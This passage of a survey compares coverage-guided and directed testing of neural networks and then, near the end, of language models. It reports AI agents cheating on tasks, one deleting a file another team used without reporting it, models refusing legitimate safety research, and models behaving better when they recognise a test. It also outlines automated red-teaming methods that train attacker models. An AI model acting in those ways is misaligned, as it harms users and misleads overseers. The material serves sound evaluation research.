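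The measure can give a score of zero even when the images differ. A thin digit with half of A's slant, (0.5, 0), scores zero alongside A because its arrow points in the same direction. Any three images with only two features also score zero, because three arrows on a flat page enclose no volume. A suite therefore needs at least as many features as images to score above zero. For large suites, the method uses an earlier layer of VGG-16 that has more features.

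The real features come from VGG-16 and have no simple names, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked that the score rises with variety that people would recognise. They started with sets of 100 images from one class and added classes one at a time until all ten were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of each feature, mostly rose too. A third measure, based on how well the images compress as a group, hardly changed and took about an hour to compute for each set, so they dropped it.

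### Coverage and diversity compared

The main experiment used six model-dataset pairs, covering digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. For each pair, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They ranked the 60 suites by each measure and by the number of clusters detected, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This gave 30 results for each measure, each comparing suites of the same size.

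| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Coverage of each layer's most active neurons | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Upper boundary coverage only | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

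Of 210 correlations between the seven coverage criteria and faults, 18 were positive and significant. If coverage were unrelated to faults, chance would produce about five. There may be a faint connection, but it is too unreliable for a tester to use.

The experiment supports the claim that varied images reveal more kinds of error, but counts against the claim that activating more neurons makes a suite varied. Testers often rely on both claims when they defend coverage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also compared geometric diversity with coverage directly, and only 13 of 175 correlations were positive and significant, so a suite could contain very different images and still activate much the same neurons.

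Poor results for neuron coverage don't justify rejecting diversity too, though supporters of directed testing reject both. A tester can stop measuring neuron coverage and still search for varied inputs, as DeepAtash does by comparing compressed descriptions of its inputs.

Geometric diversity is also more convenient, because the tester can compute it without running the model or having access to its internals or training data. Computing it took a third to a fifth as long as computing surprise coverage. All the measures took seconds for a single suite, so the time saved matters only in a search that scores thousands of suites.

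### How far to trust the diversity result

The individual correlations behind the 30 out of 30 result were modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for the three models trained on digits and clothing and the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. Squaring these values shows that diversity accounts for between 6% and 15% of the variation in the fault ranking. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a correlation in neuron coverage's favour only if it was 0.7 or more, and none of these would have qualified. The two studies therefore can't be compared by their counts of 2 out of 64 and 30 out of 30.

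The results are also surprisingly uniform. With only 60 suites behind each correlation, chance should move it up or down by about 0.13. If the true correlation were 0.31, the average of the 20 figures in that range, about a third of the results should have missed statistical significance, but all of them reached it. The coverage correlations, which came from the same random suites, varied as much as expected, from about −0.3 to 0.36. Nothing in the design obviously explains the difference, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with new suites before relying on its results.

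Another concern is that VGG-16's features are used to measure a suite's diversity and also make up most of the description used to cluster the errors. A suite that is diverse in those features might cover more clusters of any kind, including clusters unrelated to faults. To check for this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set for two of the models, including inputs the model classified correctly. They found no positive link between the number of these general clusters in a suite and the number of faults it detected. This makes the concern less serious, but using different networks to measure diversity and to cluster the errors would address it more directly.

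The models were also weak. The two handwritten-digit classifiers were 84.5% and 87.9% accurate, whereas Dong and colleagues accepted no digit model below 98%. A model that misclassifies one digit in eight makes plenty of common errors that any varied suite could reveal. In a model that is 99% accurate, the errors may be rare and scattered, and a suite of 100 images would contain about one.

For small suites, the number of clusters can also be close to the number of failures. A random suite of 100 digits contains about 12 that the more accurate classifier misreads. If that classifier's 85 clusters were equally common, those 12 errors would fall into about 11 clusters. With 1,000 digits, about 116 errors would fall into roughly 63 clusters. Yet Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that diversity showed no significant correlation with the rate of wrong answers in preliminary experiments, which they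 left out of the paper. Very unequal clusters could explain this, and publishing those experiments would help show whether they do.

Finally, the experiment used random suites of the same size, which tend to resemble one another, so it compared slightly more varied suites with slightly less varied ones. A tester would instead pick the most varied suite available, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit grows, levels off or disappears at that extreme. Aghababaeyan and colleagues leave the selection and generation of tests to later work.

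### What defenders of coverage can say

One reply is that these studies tested early criteria. Most of those criteria count neurons one at a time. The three studies that tested several coverage criteria against robustness or faults did not include NLC, which measures how neurons vary together. NLC did well at guiding a fuzzer, but that result is a count of failures, which is weak evidence about faults.

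Another reply is that the studies differ on what coverage is supposed to predict: successful attacks, resistance to small changes, the performance of a retrained detector or clusters of similar errors. A criterion could fail on all four and still be good at exposing other problems, such as mislabelled training data. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the evidence for coverage. Most validation of the early criteria used adversarial examples, and a criterion that rises when someone adds adversarial noise may not rise when a suite gains a new kind of ordinary image.

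The best defence of coverage is that it can reveal gaps in a test suite even when it correlates weakly with the number of faults found. A correlation describes the average effect of a little more coverage, and most uncovered neurons may be unimportant. Suppose a suite leaves 100 neurons inactive and only one of them is relevant to a fault. That neuron responds to broken pen strokes, which the model misreads. Activating a random few of the 100 would hardly change the number of faults found, so the correlation would be close to zero, but a tester who investigated all 100 would still find the problem. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise recommend using code coverage to identify under-tested parts of a program.

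The analogy is weaker for networks. A programmer can read an uncovered line of code and work out which input would reach it, but a tester cannot simply read an inactive neuron to find out what would activate it. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to research showing that many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so even a tester who knows what activates a neuron may not know what is missing from the test suite.

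Whether coverage goes with failures was still an open question when Guo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the older criteria to large language models, a very different kind of model.

### Equal suites and known faults

Researchers could also use planted faults to study whether coverage goes with failures. They could train accurate digit classifiers with and without a few narrow faults, as in the proposed comparison of searches, and then count the faults that each test suite exposes.

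An experiment on whether coverage goes with failures would select suites of 200 images from one large labelled pool. Some suites would be random, and others would have the highest neuron coverage, NLC or geometric diversity that a search could find. The suites need to be the same size because larger ones tend to score higher on every measure. Using existing images keeps doubtful labels out of the comparison.

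The most informative test suites would come in matched pairs. Some pairs would have the same geometric diversity but very different coverage, and others would have the same coverage but very different diversity. If the high-coverage suites exposed more of the planted faults in the first kind of pair, testers could learn something from activity inside the model that they couldn't learn from the images alone. If only diversity made a difference, testers could stop measuring neuron activity.

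The argument about gaps needs a separate trial because it concerns how people use a coverage report. Researchers could give three groups of testers the same incomplete suite and let each tester add 50 images. One group would see which neurons were inactive, another would see which kinds of image were scarce, and the third would get no guidance. If the first group exposed no more faults than the third, the list of inactive neurons would have been of no practical use to the testers.

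## Direct comparisons of directed and coverage-guided search

The correlation studies compared existing test suites, but a tester choosing a search method needs to know what each method would find on the same model. Several teams have run both directed and coverage-guided searches, and most judged the results by counting the failures or by retraining the model on them.

### A greedy search from every test image

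Wang and colleagues tested their margin and loss scores on eight classifiers, two for each of four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The search started from every image in the test set:

1. Make altered copies of the image.
2. Score each copy and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Check whether the model labels the kept copy correctly.
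4. Use the kept copy as the new starting image and repeat, for five rounds in all.

One set of experiments used natural transformations: shifts, zooms, rotations, shears, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. Another used distortions that may alter every pixel slightly.

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with three diversity-based methods. The first favours the copy whose activity inside the model differs most from that of the original image, and they ran one version that measured the difference in a middle layer and another that measured it in the logits. The second is a form of k-multisection coverage. The third, ATS, favours both varied patterns of logits and copies about which the model is uncertain.

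The table shows one CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy on the kept copies under natural transformations. Lower figures mean more failures. The model was 67.7% accurate on the original images.

| Score | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward margin | 3.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Difference in logits | 4.77% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Difference in a middle layer | 7.33% | 0.92% | 0.77% |
| k-multisection coverage | 13.66% | 5.66% | 4.51% |
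| Backward margin | 47.61% | 23.82% | 13.34% |

The forward margin did best in every round and the backward margin did worst, because the gradient predicts large changes poorly. Wang and colleagues say round-three accuracy was about 10 to 20 times lower with their forward scores than with the two difference scores. In the table, accuracy with the forward margin is 18 times lower than with the middle-layer difference score and about 7 times lower than with the logit difference score.

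These ratios compare the few images that the model still labels correctly, but the numbers of failures are almost the same. After round three, the model failed on 9,995 of the 10,000 test images with the forward margin, 9,967 with the difference in logits and 9,908 with the difference in a middle layer. It had already misclassified about 3,200 of the images before they were altered.

### Why the forward margin cannot lose round one

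The forward margin's win in the first round follows from its definition. A copy is a failure if its margin is above zero, and the forward margin keeps the copy with the highest margin. So whenever a set of copies contains a failure, the forward margin picks one, and no other score can do better on the same set.

The 3.10% in the table is therefore the share of test images for which none of the copies fooled the model, and no method of choosing among those copies could have lowered it. When at least one copy did fool the model, selecting by the difference in a middle layer found such a copy 95.6% of the time, and selecting by the difference in logits found one 98.3% of the time.

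The proof also shows that the ranking isn't needed to find these failures. The tester runs the model on every copy to compute the forward margin, and so already knows which copies fail and can save them all. DeepHunter does this, and uses coverage only to decide which of the correctly labelled copies to mutate again. Given the same copies in round one, DeepHunter and a directed search that saved every failure would find the same failures and differ only in the images they took into round two.

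The middle-layer score does save some computation, because the tester can stop partway through the network.

The guarantee covers only the first round, because after that each method starts from different images. On LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier, the forward loss score overtook the forward margin. After five rounds, 0.07% of images were still correctly labelled with the loss score, compared with 0.36% with the margin. None of the diversity scores overtook the forward margin on any of the eight models, so its lead over them in later rounds is real evidence for directed search.

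A greedy search can also lose failures it has already found. With the middle-layer score, one house-number classifier's accuracy rose from 18.57% after round two to 19.45% after round three, so some failures must have turned back into correct answers. The experiment counted only the current copy of each input, whereas a practical fuzzer would have saved the earlier failures.

### Where the gap is larger

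The near tie on CIFAR-100 doesn't extend to every model. This table gives the accuracy left after five rounds of natural transformations.

| Model | Forward margin | Difference in logits | Difference in a middle layer | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-1 | 0.36% | 3.49% | 12.30% | 71.71% |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.00% | 1.88% | 9.13% | 77.66% |
| House numbers, ResNet-9 | 0.26% | 1.09% | 9.73% | 9.92% |
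| House numbers, VGG-16 | 2.05% | 3.71% | 19.51% | 20.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.20% | 1.57% | 11.45% | 23.50% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.32% | 1.28% | 9.34% | 11.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.96% | 1.80% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.01% | 0.23% | 0.77% | 4.51% |

Coverage did very badly on handwritten digits, where the model still labelled more than 70% of the images correctly. The difference in logits stayed within about three percentage points of the forward margin on every model. The difference in logits is close to a directed score because moving the logits of a correctly labelled image far from where they started will often change the model's answer, although it can also make the model more confident in the right one.

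ATS left 15% to 18% of images correctly labelled on the six models where Wang and colleagues ran it. The ATS figures for the two CIFAR-10 models are identical in all five rounds, which looks like a copying error.

A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain these results. They ranked the same altered images by different scores and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale where identical rankings get 1 and random ones get about 0.52. The rankings by forward loss and by difference in logits had a similarity of 0.76 to 0.80 for natural transformations, but only 0.55 to 0.59, barely better than random, for small distortions.

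The main experiment also cannot test whether a directed search keeps returning the same error. Each method had to return exactly one image for each of the thousands of test images, so the variety came from the test set. The diversity scores compared only copies of a single image, so they could not make the whole suite more varied, although ATS, for example, was designed to choose a varied subset from a large pool.

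Wang and colleagues also did not count distinct faults or report having people check whether the images were still recognisable after five rounds of changes.

### Small distortions

Wang and colleagues say that with small distortions, the gradient scores were close to 10 times more effective than the diversity scores from round three onwards. By round three, the backward loss score had reduced the same CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy to 8.4%, while the diversity scores had left it at about 67%.

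The factor of 10 understates the difference in new failures, because accuracy started at only 67.7%. By the end of round three, the backward loss score had added about 5,900 failures in 10,000 images, compared with about 40 for the difference in logits.

However, the gradient-based methods computed the best distortion directly, while the others selected from only 140 random ones. The forward-margin method also selected from random distortions, so comparing it with the diversity methods is fairer. The table gives the results after five rounds.

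| Score | Source of the distortions | Accuracy left | New failures per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward loss | Calculated from the gradient | 2.06% | 6,567 |
| Forward margin | 140 random ones | 59.97% | 776 |
| Difference in logits | 140 random ones | 67.16% | 57 |
| Difference in a middle layer | 140 random ones | 67.60% | 13 |
| k-multisection coverage | 140 random ones | 67.67% | 6 |

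Directing the search helped a great deal even with random distortions, since the forward margin found about 14 times as many new failures as the best diversity score. But most of the gradient scores' lead came from calculating the distortion, which a diversity-based method could also do. DeepXplore, for instance, uses the gradient to activate chosen neurons. Wang and colleagues did not include such a method among their baselines, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would have done.

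### Failures that gradient-based retraining does not repair

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-driven search with gradient-based search, and compared models retrained on the results of each. Gradient-based search was better at uncovering defects, and retraining on its results made models more robust than retraining on the results of coverage-driven search.

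*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicates and extends experiments by Yan and colleagues. It confirms that coverage-driven search is less effective than gradient-based search. But Yan and colleagues also found that models retrained on failures found by gradient-based search still failed on inputs found by coverage-driven search.

This suggests that coverage-driven search finds failures that gradient-based search misses. If the two methods had found the same weaknesses, retraining on the gradient-based failures should have fixed many of the coverage-driven ones. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same reasoning to test whether their clusters of errors behaved like faults.

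Yan and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the kinds of change each search can make. Gradient-based search needs changes whose effect varies smoothly with their strength, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Coverage-driven search can also make changes that have no usable gradient, and a model retrained only on smooth changes might never learn to handle the others. The replication tested this by limiting coverage-driven search to smooth changes. Retraining on the failures found by gradient-based search still didn't repair those found by coverage-driven search, so the kind of change can't be the whole explanation.

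A likely reason is that the two searches explore different directions among the permitted changes. A gradient-based search changes the input in the direction that increases the model's error fastest, and retraining makes the model more robust to changes in that direction. A coverage-driven search may find wrong answers in directions that retraining hardly affected.

The result is weaker evidence about faults in the ordinary sense. Retraining against one attack may be too narrow to protect the model from other attacks of the same type. Researchers could check this by retraining a model with one gradient-based method and testing it with another. If the second method still found many failures, the mismatch would be stronger evidence about retraining than about coverage. Either way, a tester who runs only the search with the higher failure count will miss inputs that the other would have found,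 as happened with AFLGo and Katch on ordinary programs.

### RobOT: searching for useful failures

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, argue that a failure is valuable if retraining on it makes the model more robust. Their method looks for such failures with a measure called first-order loss. For an L2 limit of ε, it is:

first-order loss = ε × length of the loss gradient at the altered image

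This measure is the estimated rise in the loss from one more step of the permitted size. At a peak of the loss, both the gradient and the measure are zero. A low value therefore usually means that small changes to the image can't raise the loss much further.

RobOT's fuzzer alters images by following the gradient towards a different label and a higher first-order loss. It keeps the altered images whose first-order loss is rising or almost zero, so that retraining uses both weak and strong examples.

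Wang, Chen and colleagues ran it and ADAPT, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage, for the same length of time on classifiers of digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. They then retrained the models on the failures and measured robustness as accuracy on images altered with FGSM and PGD. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Search time | Failures: RobOT | Failures: ADAPT | Robustness: RobOT | Robustness: ADAPT |
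|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1% | 34.2% |

The coverage-guided fuzzer, ADAPT, found about a third more failures, but retraining on RobOT's failures produced more robust models. Models retrained after 10 minutes of searching with RobOT were more robust than those retrained after 20 minutes with ADAPT. Wang, Chen and colleagues explain that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around one seed, and that not all of them are useful for retraining. Supporters of coverage usually expect this kind of repetition from directed testing.

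The robustness test favoured RobOT, though. It used FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient of the loss, as does much of RobOT's search. A model retrained on RobOT's failures had therefore already seen inputs similar to those in the test.

Another experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues shows how much the results of retraining depend on the test images. They retrained models on images from FGSM and PGD, then tested them on images from three coverage-guided tools. The digit classifiers averaged 72% to 80%, depending on the tool, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers scored only 14% to 19%. They conclude that adversarial attacks alone are not enough and that retraining needs more varied tests. This agrees with the replication's finding that training on gradient-based failures leaves other failures unrepaired.

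### FuzzInsight: 84 coverage-guided set-ups

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) reported a much larger experiment on coverage-guided fuzzing in *FuzzInsight*. They tested every combination of seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four datasets: digits, house numbers, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100. Each of the 84 set-ups ran for up to 15,000 iterations.

Each run started with all the test images that the model labelled correctly. The fuzzer, a modified version of DeepHunter, applied changes such as fog, rain, blur and different lighting.

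The seven criteria led to similar levels of coverage and similar improvements after retraining, but their costs were very different:

| Criterion | Average time per dataset | Time on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 2 hours 8 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | 18 hours 35 minutes | 40 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 52 hours 29 minutes | 156 hours |

On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage, the slowest criterion, achieved lower k-multisection coverage (75.8% of sections) than fuzzing guided by latent space class dispersion (79.8%).

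Latent space class dispersion is the average distance between the model's outputs for a set of images and the typical outputs for their correct classes. Vekariya and colleagues measured it in the last layer, which has one output per class. Suppose the typical logits for class 1 are (6, 1, 1) and a seed from that class has logits (5, 2, 1):

| Image | Logits | Distance from (6, 1, 1) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
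| Seed | (5, 2, 1) | 1.4 | −3 |
| Mutant A | (3, 4, 1) | 4.2 | +1 |
| Mutant B | (9, 1, 1) | 3.0 | −8 |

The fuzzer counts both mutants as progress because their outputs are further from the typical outputs than the seed's is. Mutant A is a failure, while the model is more confident about mutant B than about the seed. The score therefore directs the search only roughly. It rewards movement away from the correct class's usual outputs but, unlike the margin, doesn't distinguish movement toward a misclassification from movement away from one.

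This criterion also differs from coverage in the usual sense, because the fuzzer compares each mutant only with its parent and doesn't check whether an earlier test already produced similar activity. The same is true of the three surprise criteria in the experiment. Only the remaining three, which count neurons or sections of their ranges, reward behaviour new to the whole suite. All seven criteria gave similar results, so a tester has little reason to do the extra record-keeping those three require.

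### Seeds mattered more than criteria

The choice of seeds had a larger effect. TensorFuzz's method mostly picks recently added images, while DeepHunter's becomes less likely to pick an image the more often it has mutated it. Vekariya and colleagues proposed Equalized Sampling, which limits the mutations descended from each original image to about 100. They measured the share of original images that led to at least one failure:

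| Way of choosing seeds | Average share used | CIFAR-100: accuracy gain on fuzzed images |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized Sampling | 77.6% | 84.1 points |
| DeepHunter | 64.6% | 77.4 points |
| TensorFuzz | 7.0% | 24.0 points |

Retraining on TensorFuzz's narrow set of failures also reduced accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test images by 42.8 points. Equalized Sampling's advantage over DeepHunter was less consistent. On images of house numbers, the two used almost the same share of seeds, and DeepHunter's method led to slightly larger gains from retraining.

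These results support using a variety of starting images. A tester can do this without measuring neurons by limiting how often the fuzzer returns to each image, and a directed search could use the same limit.

Retraining raised average accuracy on held-out fuzzed images by 77.5 percentage points, from 2.8% to 80.4%. As with DeepAtash, accuracy started near zero because the fuzzer had saved only images that the model got wrong. The gain shows that the model can learn to handle these changes, but it is large mostly because accuracy started so low.

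The held-out images weren't fully independent of the retraining images either. They came from runs guided by other criteria, but all the runs altered images from the same test set. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling used up to 99.4% of the available seeds, so the retraining and held-out images must often have been versions of the same photograph. Vekariya and colleagues used the original test images to check that retraining had done no harm, but the retraining images were made from those same images. A fairer test would set aside some original photographs before fuzzing and evaluate only on those and altered versions of them.

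### The missing baseline

All 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, and none kept mutants at random or searched for the highest margin. The experiment can therefore help a tester choose between coverage criteria, but not decide whether coverage guidance is worth using. If the fog, blur and other changes produced most of the failures by themselves, the seven criteria would give similar results because none of them mattered much. This is a realistic possibility, since random mutation found more errors than neuron coverage did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

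*FuzzInsight* needs two more sets of runs, both with Equalized Sampling and the same mutations, one keeping mutants at random and the other keeping those with the highest margins. Vekariya and colleagues plan to later categorise the faults behind the failures, which would make the comparison more useful.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) compares guided search with a random baseline on models that combine a neural network with explicit reasoning. Both searches use the same seeds, mutations, validity checks and number of model runs. Guided search found more failures in all nine dataset-model pairings. In one pairing, its failure discovery rate was 12.68%, compared with 1.13% for random search.

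The guidance in that experiment combines five signals, including two directed targets (closeness to a decision boundary and constraint violations) and novelty, which rewards exploration. The result is good evidence that guidance can help, but measuring how much the directed targets and exploration each contributed would require separate runs with each signal alone.

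## Language models: naming a behaviour or exploring for one

A classifier's answer is wrong if it differs from the label. A language model's summary of a report can't be checked against a single label, because thousands of different summaries would be acceptable. Testers also have no margin to search along, since no single output should score highest. Anyone who argues that testers have a well-defined target therefore needs a new definition of failure for these models.

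Researchers can limit tests to tasks with right answers and reuse the methods developed for classifiers. Or they can describe a bad behaviour in words, such as cheating on a task, and have people or a second model judge whether each output shows it. Most safety tests of current models rely on such descriptions.

### Neuron coverage on transformers

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. Their models ranged from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights. The tasks had right answers and were mostly classification, such as sorting news stories by topic, but also included translation and summarisation. Among the criteria were neuron coverage, boundary coverage, NLC and the newer causality-aware coverage, which measures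 how many cause-and-effect links between neurons in adjacent layers appear during the tests.

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and each neuron produces an output for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the text before computing coverage. Averaging makes the calculation manageable but can hide brief activity. If a neuron outputs 8 on one token and 0 on the other 99, its average is 0.08, so it would count as inactive at a threshold of 0.25.

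Their first experiment started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They added 5,000 altered copies that left the model's answers unchanged and, separately, 5,000 that made the answers wrong. In one case, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's answer about whether two questions meant the same thing. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each set of copies added in decoder-only models, the type used in chatbots.

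| Criterion | Harmless copies | Copies that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Errors usually added only slightly more coverage than harmless changes did. Ren and colleagues reported an average difference of 0.32% across all the models and criteria. Many of the differences are statistically significant and so probably real, but they are too small to help a tester much. Causality-aware coverage looks the most promising, because errors added significantly more of it in every type of model.

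This was a hard test for coverage, though. An adversarial text is almost identical to one the model gets right, so there is little reason to expect it to cause much new activity in the model. Supporters of coverage hope to find unfamiliar kinds of text that cause errors, and the experiment didn't include any.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two suites of near-copies, one larger than the other, made by repeatedly altering a small subset of those texts. A good criterion should rank the different texts first and the smaller suite of near-copies last. On classification tasks, the ranking was correct in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting. NLC did worst, with the correct ranking in about half of its cases.

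Another comparison used 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 combinations. A tester with labelled texts can check class balance by counting labels, so this result matters mainly for unlabelled texts.

The last experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. Each version produced 10,000 new texts for the classification tasks:

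| Guide | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Upper boundary coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of errors by 4.56 percentage points over random changes, a 29% increase. Neuron coverage alone made almost no difference.

Part of this gain may come from altering texts repeatedly. The fuzzer returned any text that raised coverage to its queue and altered it again, so later texts could contain several changes, while the random version seems to have altered only the original texts. Combining three criteria also returns more texts to the queue. A fairer baseline would return randomly chosen texts at the same rate. Ren and colleagues report that the three-criteria run took about 265 seconds but give no time for the random run, so it is unclear which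 would find more errors in a fixed time.

Testers also need access to a model's neurons to measure any of these criteria. Companies keep the internals of their strongest models private, so outside testers can usually see only those models' behaviour.

### Naming one behaviour and measuring its rate

In a directed test of a language model, the tester chooses a behaviour and measures how often it occurs. A typical test has these steps:

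1. Describe the behaviour and what counts as an instance of it.
2. Write scenarios in which it might occur, usually with the help of a language model.
3. Run the model under test in each scenario. Another model can play the user and make up the results of any tools.
4. Have a judge, often a third model, read each transcript and decide whether the behaviour occurred.
5. Divide the number of runs that showed the behaviour by the total number of runs.

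*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool, released by the AI company Anthropic, that automates testing for a named behaviour. A researcher describes one behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The paper reports results for four behaviours in 16 models.

The description and the judge together replace the label, so the target is well defined only if different judges would reach the same verdict. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own judgements. This is reassuring when comparing models, but even a good judge can overestimate the rate of a rare behaviour.

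Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. The judge flags about 29 runs, almost three times the true number, and about two-thirds of those flags are false alarms. If the behaviour occurred in 600 runs, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 548, which is close enough for most purposes. People therefore need to read the flagged transcripts most carefully when the reported rate is low.

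Gupta and colleagues also found that Bloom reliably distinguishes ordinary models from models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave. Their method is similar to planting faults in a classifier and checking whether tests expose them. The result is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour the tester has named, but it doesn't show whether a tester would have thought to name it.

The safety company Gray Swan runs directed tests on each new model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

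The reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An average like this can hide very different problems, just as a count of misclassified images can. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A model would get that score if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated in about 8% of its runs in every scenario. A developer would probably look for a specific cause in the first case and a general tendency in the second. Results for each scenario would distinguish the two cases.

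The rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. The standard test digits are meant to resemble the digits that users will write, but nobody has a representative sample of situations in which an agent might cheat. So a score of 8% is useful for comparing models on the same test, but much less useful for predicting how often a model will cheat in actual use.

### Exploring for behaviours

Anthropic released another tool, Petri, in October 2025 for testers who don't want to choose one behaviour in advance. A researcher supplies a short description, called a seed, of each scenario. An auditor model then plays the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript for many behaviours. Anthropic presents Petri as a complement to Bloom that produces a broad profile of a model's behaviour and finds new examples of misconduct.

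Petri explores widely, but it isn't coverage-driven in the strict sense, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's possible behaviours to measure coverage against. If Petri finds nothing new after 1,000 conversations, the tester knows only that that particular auditor found nothing new with those seeds.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic. Realism matters because a language model can recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that testers of digit classifiers don't have.

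Directed tests can also reveal unexpected behaviour if people read the transcripts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models frequently refused to help with safety research. A report giving only the sabotage rate would have left out these refusals.

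### Why successful attacks repeat themselves

In red teaming, testers search for inputs that make a model break its rules. They can train a second language model to write these inputs, rewarding it whenever the model being tested misbehaves. If that is the only reward, the attacking model tends to repeat the same attack with slightly different wording.

This follows from the objective. Suppose there are three kinds of attack, which succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, and the attacking model uses them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

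average reward = 0.9 × p₁ + 0.8 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃

The average reward is highest when p₁ is 1 and the others are zero. Moving any probability to the second kind lowers it, although doing so would reveal another weakness.

One remedy is to add a reward for variety. Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, is zero when the model always makes the same choice. If the tester adds β times the entropy to the reward, the best probabilities are:

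probability of an attack = e^(success rate / β) / sum of the same term for all attacks

With β = 0.2, the attacking model should use the three kinds 57%, 35% and 8% of the time. Its average success rate falls from 90% to about 83%, but it now finds all three weaknesses. DeepXplore involved a similar trade-off between the variety of failures and their number.

Entropy alone can reward superficial variety, because a model can word the same idea in a thousand ways. Curiosity-driven red teaming, a method from 2024, therefore also rewards attacks that differ from earlier ones in their wording and meaning. A simple version of the score would be:

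score = success + w × (1 − similarity to the closest earlier attack)

If w is 0.5, an attack that always succeeds but has a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one scores 1 + 0.025 = 1.025. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time and has a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the search ranks it higher.

Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, uses a grid much like the feature maps for digits. One axis might be the kind of harm and the other the style of the attack. The search keeps the best attack in each cell, so a new attack can replace only a weaker one in the same cell. Researchers call this approach quality-diversity search.

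In the same year, OpenAI researchers proposed splitting the work into two steps. Their system first generates a varied list of goals, then trains an attacking model to achieve each one and rewards it for using methods that differ from those in its earlier attempts. The attacking model can't replace a difficult goal with an easy one, because it gets credit only for the goal it was given.

All three methods search for failures and variety together, but they depend on someone's choice of what counts as different. A grid with axes for harm and style doesn't reward the search for trying longer conversations, even if the model misbehaves only after 50 messages. The search can also drift towards inputs that the judge scores wrongly, much as a search on digits can drift towards images whose true label has changed. Rewarding novelty may make this worse, since very strange text is likely to be hard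 to judge.

### A failure that nobody was testing for

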